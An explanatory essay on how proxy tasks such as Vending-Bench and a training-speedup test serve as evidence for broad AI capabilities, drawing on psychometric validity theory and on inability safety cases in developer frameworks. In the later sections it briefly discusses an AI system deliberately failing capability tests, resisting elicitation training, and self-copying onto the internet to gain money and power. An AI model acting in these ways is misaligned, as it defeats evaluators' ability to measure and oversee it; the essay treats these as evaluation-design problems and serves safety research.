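# Proxy tasks in AI capability evaluation: when a game or a narrow task can stand in for a broader capability

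## What a proxy task is and why evaluators need one

A proxy task is a task that evaluators give an AI system as a stand-in for the ability they want to measure. Evaluators at AI companies and outside institutes usually want to know about broad abilities, such as whether a model could run a business, carry out scientific research or help somebody make a weapon. They can rarely test these abilities directly, so they test something narrower and safer and treat the result as evidence about the broad ability.

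*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts a language model in charge of a simulated vending machine. The model starts with $500 and pays a $2 fee each day. It looks for wholesalers, orders stock by email, sets prices and collects the takings, and its score is its net worth when the run ends. Backlund and Petersson built the test mainly to see whether models stay coherent over long tasks. They also present it as a test of acquiring capital and managing resources, abilities an AI system would need to cause serious harm in many hypothetical scenarios.

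At each release, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports average speedups of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. Anthropic describes the exercise as a miniature research loop, and the speedup serves as evidence on whether AI can do machine-learning research.

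### The terms

The *target capability* is the ability that a claim is about, here managing resources or doing machine-learning research. A *task* is an individual problem or scenario that a model has to solve. This definition comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that called for proposals on capability evaluation in 2025. A *benchmark* is a standardized set of tasks for repeated use. The *score* is the final number, such as dollars of net worth or a speedup ratio.

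A *proxy task* is a task that evaluators test in place of the target capability, using the score as evidence about that capability. Whether a task is a proxy depends on how its score is used. If an engineer only wants faster training code, the speedup directly measures what they want. The same test becomes a proxy when someone uses it to draw a conclusion about research.

Scores also don't show why a model did well or badly. Net worth in Vending-Bench is the sum of cash in hand, cash still in the machine and unsold stock at wholesale prices, and two models can reach the same total for quite different reasons. *AutoVend* (2026), a later benchmark of vending operations, argues that for simulated businesses in general, final outcomes alone reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails.

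A *criterion* is a direct observation of the target in real conditions, used to check a proxy. For the vending machine, it would be the record of a model running an actual shop. For research, it would be the change in the pace of work at a laboratory that uses the model. METR, an independent organisation that measures AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 studying this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This is much closer to the target than a timed coding exercise, but it is not a clean criterion, because METR derived the 1.9 from benchmark scores, which are themselves proxies.

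The *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and turns during a test. In Vending-Bench, it is a simple loop that feeds the model the last 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history. The model also gets three kinds of memory store, email, a search engine and a helper agent for physical jobs such as stocking the machine. The same model might earn more or less with a different harness.

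*Elicitation* is the prompting, tools, training and budget that evaluators use to get the best performance from a model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), cites a case in which researchers improved performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times with techniques including tool use and step-by-step reasoning. A low score may therefore mean that the evaluators stopped elicitation too early. Shah and colleagues call the right amount of elicitation an open question, since some further improvement is always possible.

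Last, a *capability threshold* is a stated level of a capability at which a developer or regulator must act. Anthropic has one for AI research. Rodriguez (2026), in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, puts it in plain words: the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds its own successor.)

### Samples, components and precursors

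People often use "proxy" for any test that doesn't measure the full target capability. This blurs important differences between such tests, because the inference from score to claim can fail at different steps.

A *sample* consists of pieces of the real work. Anthropic took 129 moments from actual sessions in which its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had gone off on a detour. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the human's was better, and it chose Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. The inference here is from some research decisions to others, so the main concern is how the moments were selected. Anthropic deliberately picked moments at which the human's choice had room for improvement, and it says the comparison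 is not like for like. Using more moments, chosen at random, would fix that. More runs of Vending-Bench would not fix its problem, because the inference there is from simulated trade to something else.

A *component* is a skill that forms part of the target. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results, which Anthropic calls a prerequisite for original research. AI systems went from succeeding roughly 20% of the time in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. If reproduction is a prerequisite, a model that cannot do it cannot do original research. But research also requires choosing questions and deciding which results to trust, and Anthropic reports large gaps in that kind of judgement. Anthropic also limits its conclusion from the speedup test to a component, saying that Claude has become superhuman at optimizing steps within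 a clearly defined experiment. Treating the same test's figure of 52 as a measure of research ability in general would be using a component as a proxy.

A *precursor* is an ability that evaluators expect to appear before the target ability. Open Philanthropy treats skill at AI research and development (R&D) as a leading indicator of skill at R&D in other fields, such as biology and chemistry, because machine learning offers relatively quick feedback, needs little physical work and has plenty of training data. This precursor is not a component, since machine learning is not part of chemistry. It works as an early warning only while the expected order holds. If models became good at chemistry first, a poor score at machine learning would be falsely reassuring. Open Philanthropy also counts Cybench, a set of security exercises, as a measure of a precursor to catastrophic cyber capabilities,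 because the exercises do not directly test, for example, whether a model can discover the most valuable kinds of unknown software flaws.

### Why not test the real thing?

Some capabilities are too dangerous to test directly. For example, evaluators cannot responsibly let an amateur try to build a biological weapon with an AI model's help. As Shah and colleagues note, they can instead check whether the model helps that person pass a multiple-choice test on how to synthesize a pathogen. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, call this the proxy task challenge. They want researchers to measure how much a model increases a person's ability to do harm, but acknowledge that only safe stand-ins are ethical and that performance on them does not always predict what happens in real settings.

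Cost is a more ordinary obstacle. A full test of AI research ability might mean giving a model a large training project, which would require expensive computing; Anthropic's speedup test uses a small model instead. Even the stand-ins can be expensive. One Vending-Bench run uses around 25 million tokens and takes five to ten hours, and Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. Open Philanthropy hopes that cheap evaluations might one day predict important capability levels, or at least tell evaluators when an expensive evaluation is worth running. *PACE* (2026) attempts such prediction, using a fixed set of items from 19 existing benchmarks to stand in for four benchmarks of agentic work, in which a model acts over many steps with tools. It was calibrated on only 14 models, and the paper warns that a developer who knew the items could train for them without improving the underlying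 ability. It is also a proxy for other proxies, since the four agentic benchmarks themselves stand in for real jobs.

Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a large study with human participants can also take months to plan, run and analyze, while models advance from week to week. A result may describe a model that its developer has already replaced. They propose estimating each new minor version's effect from its ordinary benchmark scores and running human trials only as spot checks or when the estimate passes a preset limit.

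The remaining reason is that the target capability can be vague, and this causes the most trouble. Shah and colleagues discuss a threshold for helping an amateur build a bioweapon that "meaningfully" increases their ability to cause severe harm. Before anyone can test for that, somebody has to decide how much is meaningful and which weapons count, which they say takes an enormous amount of threat modeling (working out who might do what with which abilities). "Managing resources" is even vaguer, because it doesn't specify which resources, how many, or against whose opposition. Vending-Bench stipulates these details, with $500, twelve slots and a $2 fee. That precision is useful, but it applies only to the task and leaves the target as vague as before. A bigger budget can overcome cost and sometimes time, but a vague target both prevents a direct test and leaves evaluators with nothing definite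 to check the proxy against.

### How safety frameworks use proxy scores

Several AI developers have published safety frameworks, in which they commit to precautions that depend on what their models can do. Proxy scores do much of the work in these documents. The account by Shah and colleagues, from April 2025, lays out the reasoning for misuse by people with bad intentions:

1. Threat modelers describe plausible ways in which someone could cause severe harm with a model, and set capability thresholds accordingly.
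2. Evaluators assemble a suite of tasks that they believe to be closely correlated with the abilities that such harm requires, and tie each threshold to a concrete score.
3. They elicit the model's performance with about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would spend.
4. If the model still does badly, they count this as evidence that it lacks the capability and needs no special safeguards.

Shah and colleagues call the result an *inability safety case*. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. Because nobody can run evaluations constantly, developers also leave a safety buffer by setting the alarm score below the threshold. The gap, measured in computing power or months, gives them time to prepare once a model reaches the alarm score. The argument is weak at the second step, where evaluators rely on their belief that performance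 on the tasks correlates with harmful ability. Any error in that belief carries into every later step.

It is also easier to infer from a low score that a capability is absent than to infer from a high score that it is present. Anthropic faced the problem of high scores in 2026. The table of contents of its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a model) lists "LLM training" among the AI R&D evaluations, in the same chapter as a determination of the model's safety level. Two months later, Mythos Preview exceeded top human performance on every automated R&D task in the suite, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of that model's card. Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed the R&D threshold, because it could not yet substitute for the company's research scientists and engineers, though it was less confident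 in this judgment than for any earlier model. The main evidence came from staff who had used the model extensively in their daily work, so Anthropic was relying on something like an informal criterion once the proxy tasks could no longer measure further improvement.

Anthropic reasoned in the same way in July, when it wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model was "not close to substituting" for its researchers and did not cross the threshold. In September, a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic uses for testing ran an influence campaign as a test and scored within the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic qualified the score because the test appeared saturated, with little room for higher scores, and because its targets were simulated. Both objections are reasonable, but the one about simulated targets would have applied equally to a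 low score.

Neither judgement about research should be taken as current. Anthropic said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached the R&D threshold. In November, after METR's investigation, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). The two statements may not contradict each other, since METR's findings run to October and cover newer, unreleased models. But METR needed 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data to reach its findings, and models had scored well past human level on the speedup test since April. METR's review of public models later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), has a title that continues "and are getting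 harder to measure".

Developers will keep using narrow tasks because broad capabilities will remain dangerous, expensive or slow to test directly, or too vague to test at all, and they will keep basing large decisions partly on the scores. What must be true for a model's net worth in a simulated shop to support a claim about how well it manages resources, or for its speedup of one training program to support a claim about how well it does research?

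## What makes a test valid

Psychologists faced this question long before AI evaluators did, because they also measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence and anxiety. They call such a thing a *construct*, and *construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of it. "Managing resources" and "doing machine-learning research" are constructs.

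### Abilities known through their relations

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) discuss cases where a tester has no criterion that fully captures the quality in question. They imagine a test, X, that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is all a psychologist needs to predict sweating. But a psychologist who says that X measures proneness to anxiety is interpreting the correlation, and other interpretations are possible. For example, X might measure academic ambition.

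Further findings can show whether X measures anxiety or ambition. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, which is evidence against ambition. The psychologist can now be fairly confident that X measures anxiety, provided that the current theory of anxiety can explain the correlations found and does not predict any that were absent.

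Cronbach and Meehl call such a theory a *nomological network*, a set of laws that connect constructs to each other and to what people can observe. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, so learning more about anxiety means adding connections or making them more exact. Some of the laws must involve observations, since otherwise no result could count against the test. For "managing resources" in language models, the network barely exists. No established theory specifies how strongly performance at handling a budget should correlate with performance at running a vending machine, though it's easy to guess that a model good at managing resources should do well at both.

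A test can also become more trustworthy than the criterion that first supported it. People originally judged temperature by touch, and thermometer readings roughly matched their judgments. Thermometers then turned out to be more consistent, physicists developed a theory that explained the readings, and people stopped treating touch as the standard. Similarly, a simulated shop could become a better guide to a model's ability than a real shop, where the model might lose money because of a bad location. But many of the simulation's predictions would have to be confirmed first.

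Cronbach and Meehl treat construct validity as a matter of degree and show how to set rough limits on it. Suppose psychologists define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a supposed creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives 0.16, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, squaring that correlation gives a tentative lower limit of 36% for creativity's share of the variation. The share then lies between 36% and 84%, which is a wide range but more informative than calling the test valid.

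### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have since named the kinds of evidence that can support an interpretation of a score. The examples below are findings that would count as evidence about the shop game, whether or not anyone has looked for them.

| Evidence | What it consists of | Example from the shop game |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The test looks like a test of the target | Buying stock and setting prices looks like managing resources |
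| Content | The tasks cover the important parts of the target | Experts list what managing resources involves and find most of it in the game |
| Convergent | Scores agree with other tests of the same target | Models that earn the most in the shop also do best at running a simulated household budget |
| Discriminant | Scores do not simply follow abilities that the test is not meant to measure | Net worth has little relation to how well models answer trivia questions |
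| Predictive | Scores forecast later performance on the criterion | Models that earn more in the game go on to earn more in a real shop |

Face evidence is the easiest kind to collect and the least reliable. Cronbach and Meehl point out that the rising mercury in a thermometer doesn't look like a measure of heat. Discriminant evidence is easy to neglect, but convergent evidence is hard to interpret without it. If the same models came top in the shop, the budget and the trivia quiz, the similar rankings on the first two might only show that some models are better at nearly everything.

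### What a test leaves out and what it lets in

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two ways a score can fail to represent its construct. The test may be too narrow to cover important parts of the construct, or something other than the construct may affect the score. Messick thought that every assessment has both problems to some extent.

Factors unrelated to the ability being tested can raise or lower scores. A chemistry exam written in difficult prose understates how much chemistry poor readers know. A musician who already knows the piece in a sight-reading test will score higher than their sight-reading warrants. In the shop game, a model might lose money because it kept formatting its orders wrongly, or make money because its training data included a description of how the simulated customers behave.

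Deciding what is irrelevant can be difficult, and Messick calls it contentious. Skill at explaining mathematics might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of "mathematical power", a broader ability for which the American council of mathematics teachers set a standard. The shop game raises the same problem because the model has to email wholesalers. Skill at writing emails contaminates the score if the test is meant to measure planning stock, but it is relevant if the test is meant to measure running a business. An evaluator who leaves "managing resources" vague therefore cannot tell which parts of the score are contamination.

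Messick also held that validity belongs to how a score is interpreted and used, rather than to the test, so the same test can support one interpretation but not another. He accepted that testers must sometimes do without a criterion, for example because their sample is too small or the criterion is contaminated. They must then rely more on other evidence and make a compelling case that it is enough. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities are nearly always in this position, because they can't responsibly collect criterion data.

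### Validity as an argument and validity as a fact

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, observed that the literature gave testers plenty of guidance on how to collect evidence but much less on which evidence a particular case needs. He proposed choosing the evidence based on the details of how the score is interpreted. In the developed form of his approach, testers write out the inferences that lead from the score to the claim, then evaluate each one.

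Basing a decision on a Vending-Bench result takes four inferences, and success at one doesn't make up for failure at another. *Scoring* goes from the events of a run to a net worth, and an evaluator can support it by checking that the simulator counts cash and stock correctly. *Generalization* goes from five runs to the model's average result over many runs of the same game, and the spread between runs helps show how reliable that estimate is. *Extrapolation* goes from the game to managing resources elsewhere, which requires convergent or predictive evidence. The *decision* goes from the estimated ability to an action, such as tightening security, and requires reasons for acting at that level of ability.

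In *The concept of validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden proposed a much simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Under this definition, validity is a fact about the world that doesn't depend on what evidence anyone has collected. Researchers gather evidence to find out whether a test is valid.

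This view also shows that too many things fit a loose network. If "managing resources" means whatever helps a model run a shop and keep to a budget, then a good memory and a general ability to follow instructions both fit the description.

The two approaches differ on whether "resource management" names a single attribute of a language model. Running the vending machine involves setting prices, ordering stock before it runs out, keeping track of deliveries and getting a fair price from wholesalers. These tasks may all draw on one attribute, so that a model with more of it does better at each. Alternatively, "resource management" may be only a label for similar-looking tasks, in which case a model could be excellent at pricing but poor at tracking deliveries.

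On Kane's approach, a label is acceptable as long as the evaluator says which tasks it covers and supports the inference from the game to those tasks. For example, the evaluator might claim that models reaching a high net worth in the game would also do well at running small shops and household budgets, and then test them on both.

Borsboom and colleagues hold that a test can be valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists. If resource management is not a real attribute of models, it can't cause their scores, and Vending-Bench is not a valid measure of it, however well it predicts profits. The game might still be a valid measure of something else, such as the ability to stay coherent over a long task, which Backlund and Petersson mainly built it to test. Validity also requires that differences between models in the attribute cause differences in their scores, but this doesn't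 require a separate resource-management mechanism inside each model.

An experiment could help decide whether these skills share an attribute or only a label. Researchers could train a model to handle budgets and then run it in the shop again. If its net worth also rose but its scores on unrelated tasks did not, that would favour a shared attribute. If only its budgeting improved, that would suggest the skills are separate, although the training might just have taught the model a narrow trick. Cronbach and Meehl reason similarly about coaching, which supports a test if pupils' schoolwork improves along with their scores and counts against it if only the scores rise.

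Kane's approach is the more practical of the two, since evaluators can make and check limited claims without settling whether the attribute exists. But claims about dangerous capabilities usually extend to situations that nobody has tested, so evaluators need a reason to extrapolate. The attribute that Borsboom and colleagues require can provide one. If a single attribute causes success across many tasks, evaluators have a reason to expect a high score to carry over to a new task of the same kind. If "resource management" is only a label, they lose that reason and must justify the extrapolation separately for each new kind of task.

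### Claims about a criterion and claims about a construct

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply these ideas to AI. They first distinguish claims about a construct from claims about a criterion, a word they use broadly for anything people can measure directly, including performance on another test.

Suppose an AI system accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. One might claim that it can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook. This is a claim about a criterion, and one can check it by giving the system those questions. A claim that the system has reached human-expert-level mathematical reasoning is about a construct, and no single set of questions would settle it. Salaudeen and colleagues note that human reasoning also involves common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's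 own thinking, which olympiad problems reveal little about.

A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. A good sample of textbook questions is enough to support the textbook claim. The reasoning claim requires evidence that the problems cover the important parts of reasoning, and that the scores agree with other measures of reasoning and don't merely reflect something else, such as familiarity with competition problems. A claim about a criterion also needs extra support when someone infers it through a construct. For example, someone might argue that olympiad success shows mathematical reasoning, and that mathematical reasoning will bring success with the textbook. Both inferences need support, even though the conclusion is easy to check.

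The shop game can support both kinds of claim. "This model would make a profit from a real vending machine in this office over the next three months" is a claim about a criterion, and someone could check it by installing the machine and counting the money. "This model is good at managing resources" is a claim about a construct. Even three profitable months in the office would be only one more piece of evidence for it.

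Salaudeen and colleagues don't want evaluators to discard a test because it fails to support the broadest claim. Olympiad accuracy can be a poor measure of reasoning and still be good evidence about textbook algebra. They worry that people act on the broad claims. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and the classification brings additional obligations for developers. If the benchmarks don't capture the risk, they could give regulators a false sense of security.

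### How well benchmarks do

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often developers of language-model benchmarks deal with these problems. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A language model then screened out clearly off-topic articles, leaving 522, and human experts chose the final 445.

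For each article, one of 29 experts answered questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks and scoring it used, and what its developers claimed. A second reviewer sorted the answers into simpler categories, and the first reviewer checked the result. The team also had 46 of the articles reviewed twice. Average agreement was 0.524, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. This is moderate, so small differences between the percentages don't mean much.

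In 78.2% of the articles, the developers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Developers treated the thing they were measuring as a combination of several abilities in 61.2% of cases. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% relied entirely on artificial ones. In 12.3% of cases, the developers took all their items from data that was easy to get. Developers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models in only 16.0% of cases.

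Evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the articles. The reviewers' standard was fairly lenient, and they counted cases where developers merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. A smaller share, 31.2%, included a comparison with a more realistic setting, which is the closest thing in the review to checking a proxy against its criterion.

Psychology has validation problems too. According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's programme, and the construct validity of many popular measures remains unknown. Bean and colleagues' review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so its percentages may not describe the tests that developers use in their safety frameworks.

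Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Developers should:

- define what they want to measure, and measure its components separately;
- control for unrelated skills that could affect the score;
- choose items that represent the whole range of possible tasks;
- explain the limitations of any data they reuse;
- check whether models have already seen the items in training;
- use statistical methods when comparing models;
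- study the errors that models make;
- justify the claim that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to.

For the shop game, the first of these would mean reporting how well a model sets prices, orders stock and keeps records, as well as its net worth. The second would mean checking first whether the model can use the email tool and send a correct order. Losses caused mostly by bad purchasing decisions would support reading net worth as a measure of managing resources, while losses caused mostly by malformed orders would count against that reading.

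Bean and colleagues apply their list to GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths problems. They judge it a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, although models did noticeably worse on newly written questions of the same type, probably because the models had seen the originals in training. They are more doubtful about using the scores to draw conclusions about logical reasoning, which is the same step from a criterion to a construct that Salaudeen and colleagues warn about.

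### When a model takes a human test

Human exams and other existing sources supplied items for 38.2% of the benchmarks in the review. A good score on a human exam may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people", and the correlations that give human tests their meaning come from people. A student who passes a difficult exam can usually do many things the exam doesn't cover, because students learn these things together and in a similar order. A model learns differently, so it may get the same score without having those other abilities.

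Bean and colleagues give two examples. AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A person who can solve them can generally handle larger numbers given time and paper, but Bean and colleagues argue that a language model's success on these problems wouldn't predict its performance with larger numbers. Human exams also rarely repeat a question in different words, since there's little reason to expect a student who understood it once to fail the second time. Repeating a question would be informative for language models because they can be sensitive to small changes in wording.

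The best reply is that the objection applies to only one way of using a test. Cronbach and Meehl mention an older distinction between tests that are samples of the target behaviour and tests that are only signs of it. An employer who uses a block puzzle to choose factory workers is using a sign, and the score is useful only while it correlates with factory work. A typing test for typists is a sample, so it is meaningful without any correlation among people. Anthropic's speedup test is also a sample when the only goal is faster code. When a test is a sign, researchers can measure the correlations again among language models, which are a new group. Messick regarded it as a permanent empirical question whether a score keeps its meaning across different groups and settings.

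This reply shows that a human test can be useful for models, but evaluators still have to measure the correlations among models, and there are few distinct models to measure them on. PACE, for example, was calibrated on only 14 models. Many models also share training data and methods, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of people would.

Most proxy tasks are also partly samples and partly signs. Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson designed for models, is a sample of a model's ability to run a simulated vending machine and a sign of its ability to manage resources in general. Much of its appeal comes from what we know about people. A person who turned $500 into a thriving business would probably be good with money elsewhere, because people who have some of the relevant skills tend to have the others. Evaluators have to test language models on other tasks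 to find out whether the same is true of them.

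## What failing a proxy shows and what passing shows

Suppose one model goes bankrupt in the shop game and another finishes with a large profit. It is tempting to conclude that the bankrupt model can't manage resources and that the profitable one can. These conclusions need different premises, and a task that supports one may do little for the other. (A model *passes* when it succeeds at the task, so for a dangerous capability passing is the worrying result.)

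The argument from failure goes:

1. Any system that has the target capability can do the proxy task.
2. The evaluators got the model's best performance.
3. The model failed the proxy task.
4. So the model lacks the target capability.

The argument from success is shorter:

1. Only a system that has the target capability can do the proxy task.
2. The model did the proxy task.
3. So the model has the target capability.

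Failing a proxy shows that a model lacks the broader capability only if the proxy is *necessary*, meaning that every capable system would pass it. Passing shows that a model has the capability only if the proxy is *sufficient*, meaning that every incapable system would fail it. Only the inference from failure also requires good elicitation, because a model that passes despite bad prompting has still passed.

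Passing a single task is rarely both necessary and sufficient for a broader capability. Sending a correct order to a wholesaler is close to necessary for running a shop, but plenty of models that can do it would ruin the business. Multiplying the starting money by ten during a simulated recession is closer to sufficient, but a competent manager could fail at it. Making a task easier usually brings it closer to necessary and further from sufficient, and making it harder does the reverse.

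### Other paths to the same goal

Safety frameworks rely mainly on the argument from failure. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain that this argument assumes a system that fails a good proxy cannot succeed at the more complex dangerous task. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which lays out such an argument for cyberattacks, likewise requires that if a system fails the proxies, the risk is of no concern.

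Failing a proxy task doesn't rule out the broader capability if the model can reach the same goal in a way the evaluators didn't anticipate. Suppose a model fails a test of finding new flaws in a company's software. It might still get into the company's network by persuading an employee to hand over a password. The test result was correct, but the model didn't need to find new flaws to get in.

Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could defend the condition for misuse by people. Evaluators would have to understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do, which takes a lot of expertise but is at least a definite standard. They can also give themselves advantages over attackers, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. These advantages disappear if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

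For an AI system acting on its own, they currently see no way to defend the condition. The system might cause harm in ways that no human would think of and that don't require the proxy skill. Evaluators would also need to find nearly the full extent of its abilities, whereas for misuse they only need to find what people could get it to do. The system might also fail the proxy task on purpose.

The two cases differ less as people delegate more to models. An attacker who asks a chatbot for advice still has to choose a plan, but one who gives an agent a goal leaves that choice to the agent. OpenAI's definition of "Critical" cyber capability includes a model that can devise and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets given only a high-level goal. For such a model, knowing how human attackers work is not enough to show that a skill is necessary for an attack, even when a human starts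 it.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify these assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. They think development should stop if the justifications are inadequate. This is a demanding rule, since they believe many of the assumptions can't currently be justified well.

### The inability argument in full

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) breaks the argument from failure into six premises. The argument is meant to show that a model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if anyone could download it and remove its restrictions. It relies on a *red team*, a group that looks for ways to misuse or break a system.

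1. The red team has identified strategies that users or the AI system could use to cause an unacceptable outcome.
2. It has designed proxy tasks such that a system unable to do them is unable to carry out those strategies.
3. The system can't do the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training aimed at those tasks.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the abilities that the tasks require.
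5. The system will remain unable to do the tasks while it is in use, even if it learns or people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with the users and the AI system.

Premise 2 is Barnett and Thiergart's necessity condition. An example from Clymer and colleagues shows how hard it is to satisfy. The unacceptable outcome is an AI system acquiring destructive power, and the system's strategy is to survive and copy itself on the internet while making money. The proxy task is to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. A system that can't do this might still make money some other way, so failing the task would be weak evidence that it can't carry out the strategy. Clymer and colleagues present the example as an illustration, and a real safety case would need more tasks.

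Premises 3 and 4 separate what the evaluators did to elicit an ability from whether it worked. Clymer and colleagues' gold standard for elicitation is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on human demonstrations of the tasks. This can miss an ability if the model would naturally do the task differently from the demonstrators, there are too few demonstrations, or the training goes wrong. A sufficiently advanced system might also resist the training. Clymer and colleagues consider failure after reinforcement learning weaker evidence of inability, because this method strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward without directly encouraging intelligent exploration.

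Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) put premise 3 into practice at OpenAI when they studied the risks of releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. They trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a malicious user might. It still scored below o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" capability level in both fields. This comparison avoids setting a pass mark from scratch, but it assumes that OpenAI judged o3 correctly and that the lower-scoring model is less dangerous. For biology they used reinforcement learning with web browsing, so by the standard of Clymer and colleagues the result is weaker evidence than a failure after training on good demonstrations would have been.

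Clymer and colleagues think that failing a capability test can be strong evidence that a model is safe if there is a large *margin of safety*, meaning that the model is far from having the dangerous capability. Evaluators can estimate the margin by also testing the model on easier versions of the task and its components. Clymer and colleagues give GPT-2, an early and weak language model, as an example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They don't expect the argument to keep working as models improve, since a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

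Barnett and Thiergart (2024) are more pessimistic in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argue that passing a test shows a model can do at least that much, but failing doesn't show that it can't, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have done enough to elicit the capability. For example, a new harness raised the share of one type of software flaw that GPT-4 Turbo could exploit from 5% to 71% on a single attempt, and to 100% with several attempts. They add that a model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might learn what it lacks from information it encounters while working.

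A margin of safety doesn't fully answer this objection, because evaluators have to know how large it should be. The GPT-4 Turbo example shows how much a score can rise without any new training. But no plausible harness would have enabled GPT-2 to plan a bioweapon, so a failure can sometimes be convincing evidence that a model lacks a capability. The two papers disagree mainly about models close to the threshold, where developers most need an answer.

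### The same arguments with probabilities

In practice, passing a proxy is never perfectly necessary or sufficient for having the target capability, so evaluators can ask how much a result should change the probability that a model has it. As a hypothetical example, suppose they put that probability at 10% before the test and believe that 95% of capable models and 40% of incapable ones would pass.

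Imagine 10,000 such models. Of the 1,000 capable ones, 950 pass and 50 fail. Of the 9,000 incapable ones, 3,600 pass and 5,400 fail. The probability that a failing model is nevertheless capable is

50 / (50 + 5,400) ≈ 0.9%,

and the probability that a passing model is capable is

950 / (950 + 3,600) ≈ 21%.

So failing the proxy cuts the probability that a system has the broader capability by a factor of about eleven, while passing only doubles it, because almost every system with the capability passes but many that pass lack it.

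Now suppose there is another path to the target, so only 60% of capable models have the proxy skill. Then 400 capable models fail, and the probability that a model is capable after a failure is 400 / (400 + 5,400), or about 7%. The same failure now barely lowers the evaluators' estimate from the initial 10%. Poor elicitation has the same effect, because capable models that have the proxy skill but don't show it also fail.

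The starting probability also matters. If evaluators began with a 50% probability that the model had the capability, a failure on the original test would lower it to about 8%, which might still be too high for a catastrophic capability. A developer that keeps using the same test on more capable models should therefore find each failure less reassuring, even if the test remains just as accurate.

The 95% is the hardest figure to obtain. Evaluators could estimate it by testing many models that have the dangerous capability, but they are usually trying to catch the first such model. They can test human experts, who have the target skill, but this shows only whether people need the proxy skill. A good way to understand Barnett and Thiergart's objection is that failure would be strong evidence if the 95% were right, but evaluators often cannot show that it is.

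### Ruling a capability out

OpenAI tries to use necessary proxies in its cyber tests. Its "High" level covers models that could automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of important software flaws. OpenAI analysed past incidents that caused severe harm in these ways and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It chose a benchmark for each skill and calls excelling on all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High.

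OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) applies the argument from failure. In December 2025, the company judged that GPT-5.2-Codex did not reach High capability because it was not consistent enough. Seven weeks later, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to pass all three thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) correctly treats this pass on a necessary proxy as inconclusive. It says that there is no definitive evidence either way, and that the company is treating the model as High because it can no longer rule out High capability.

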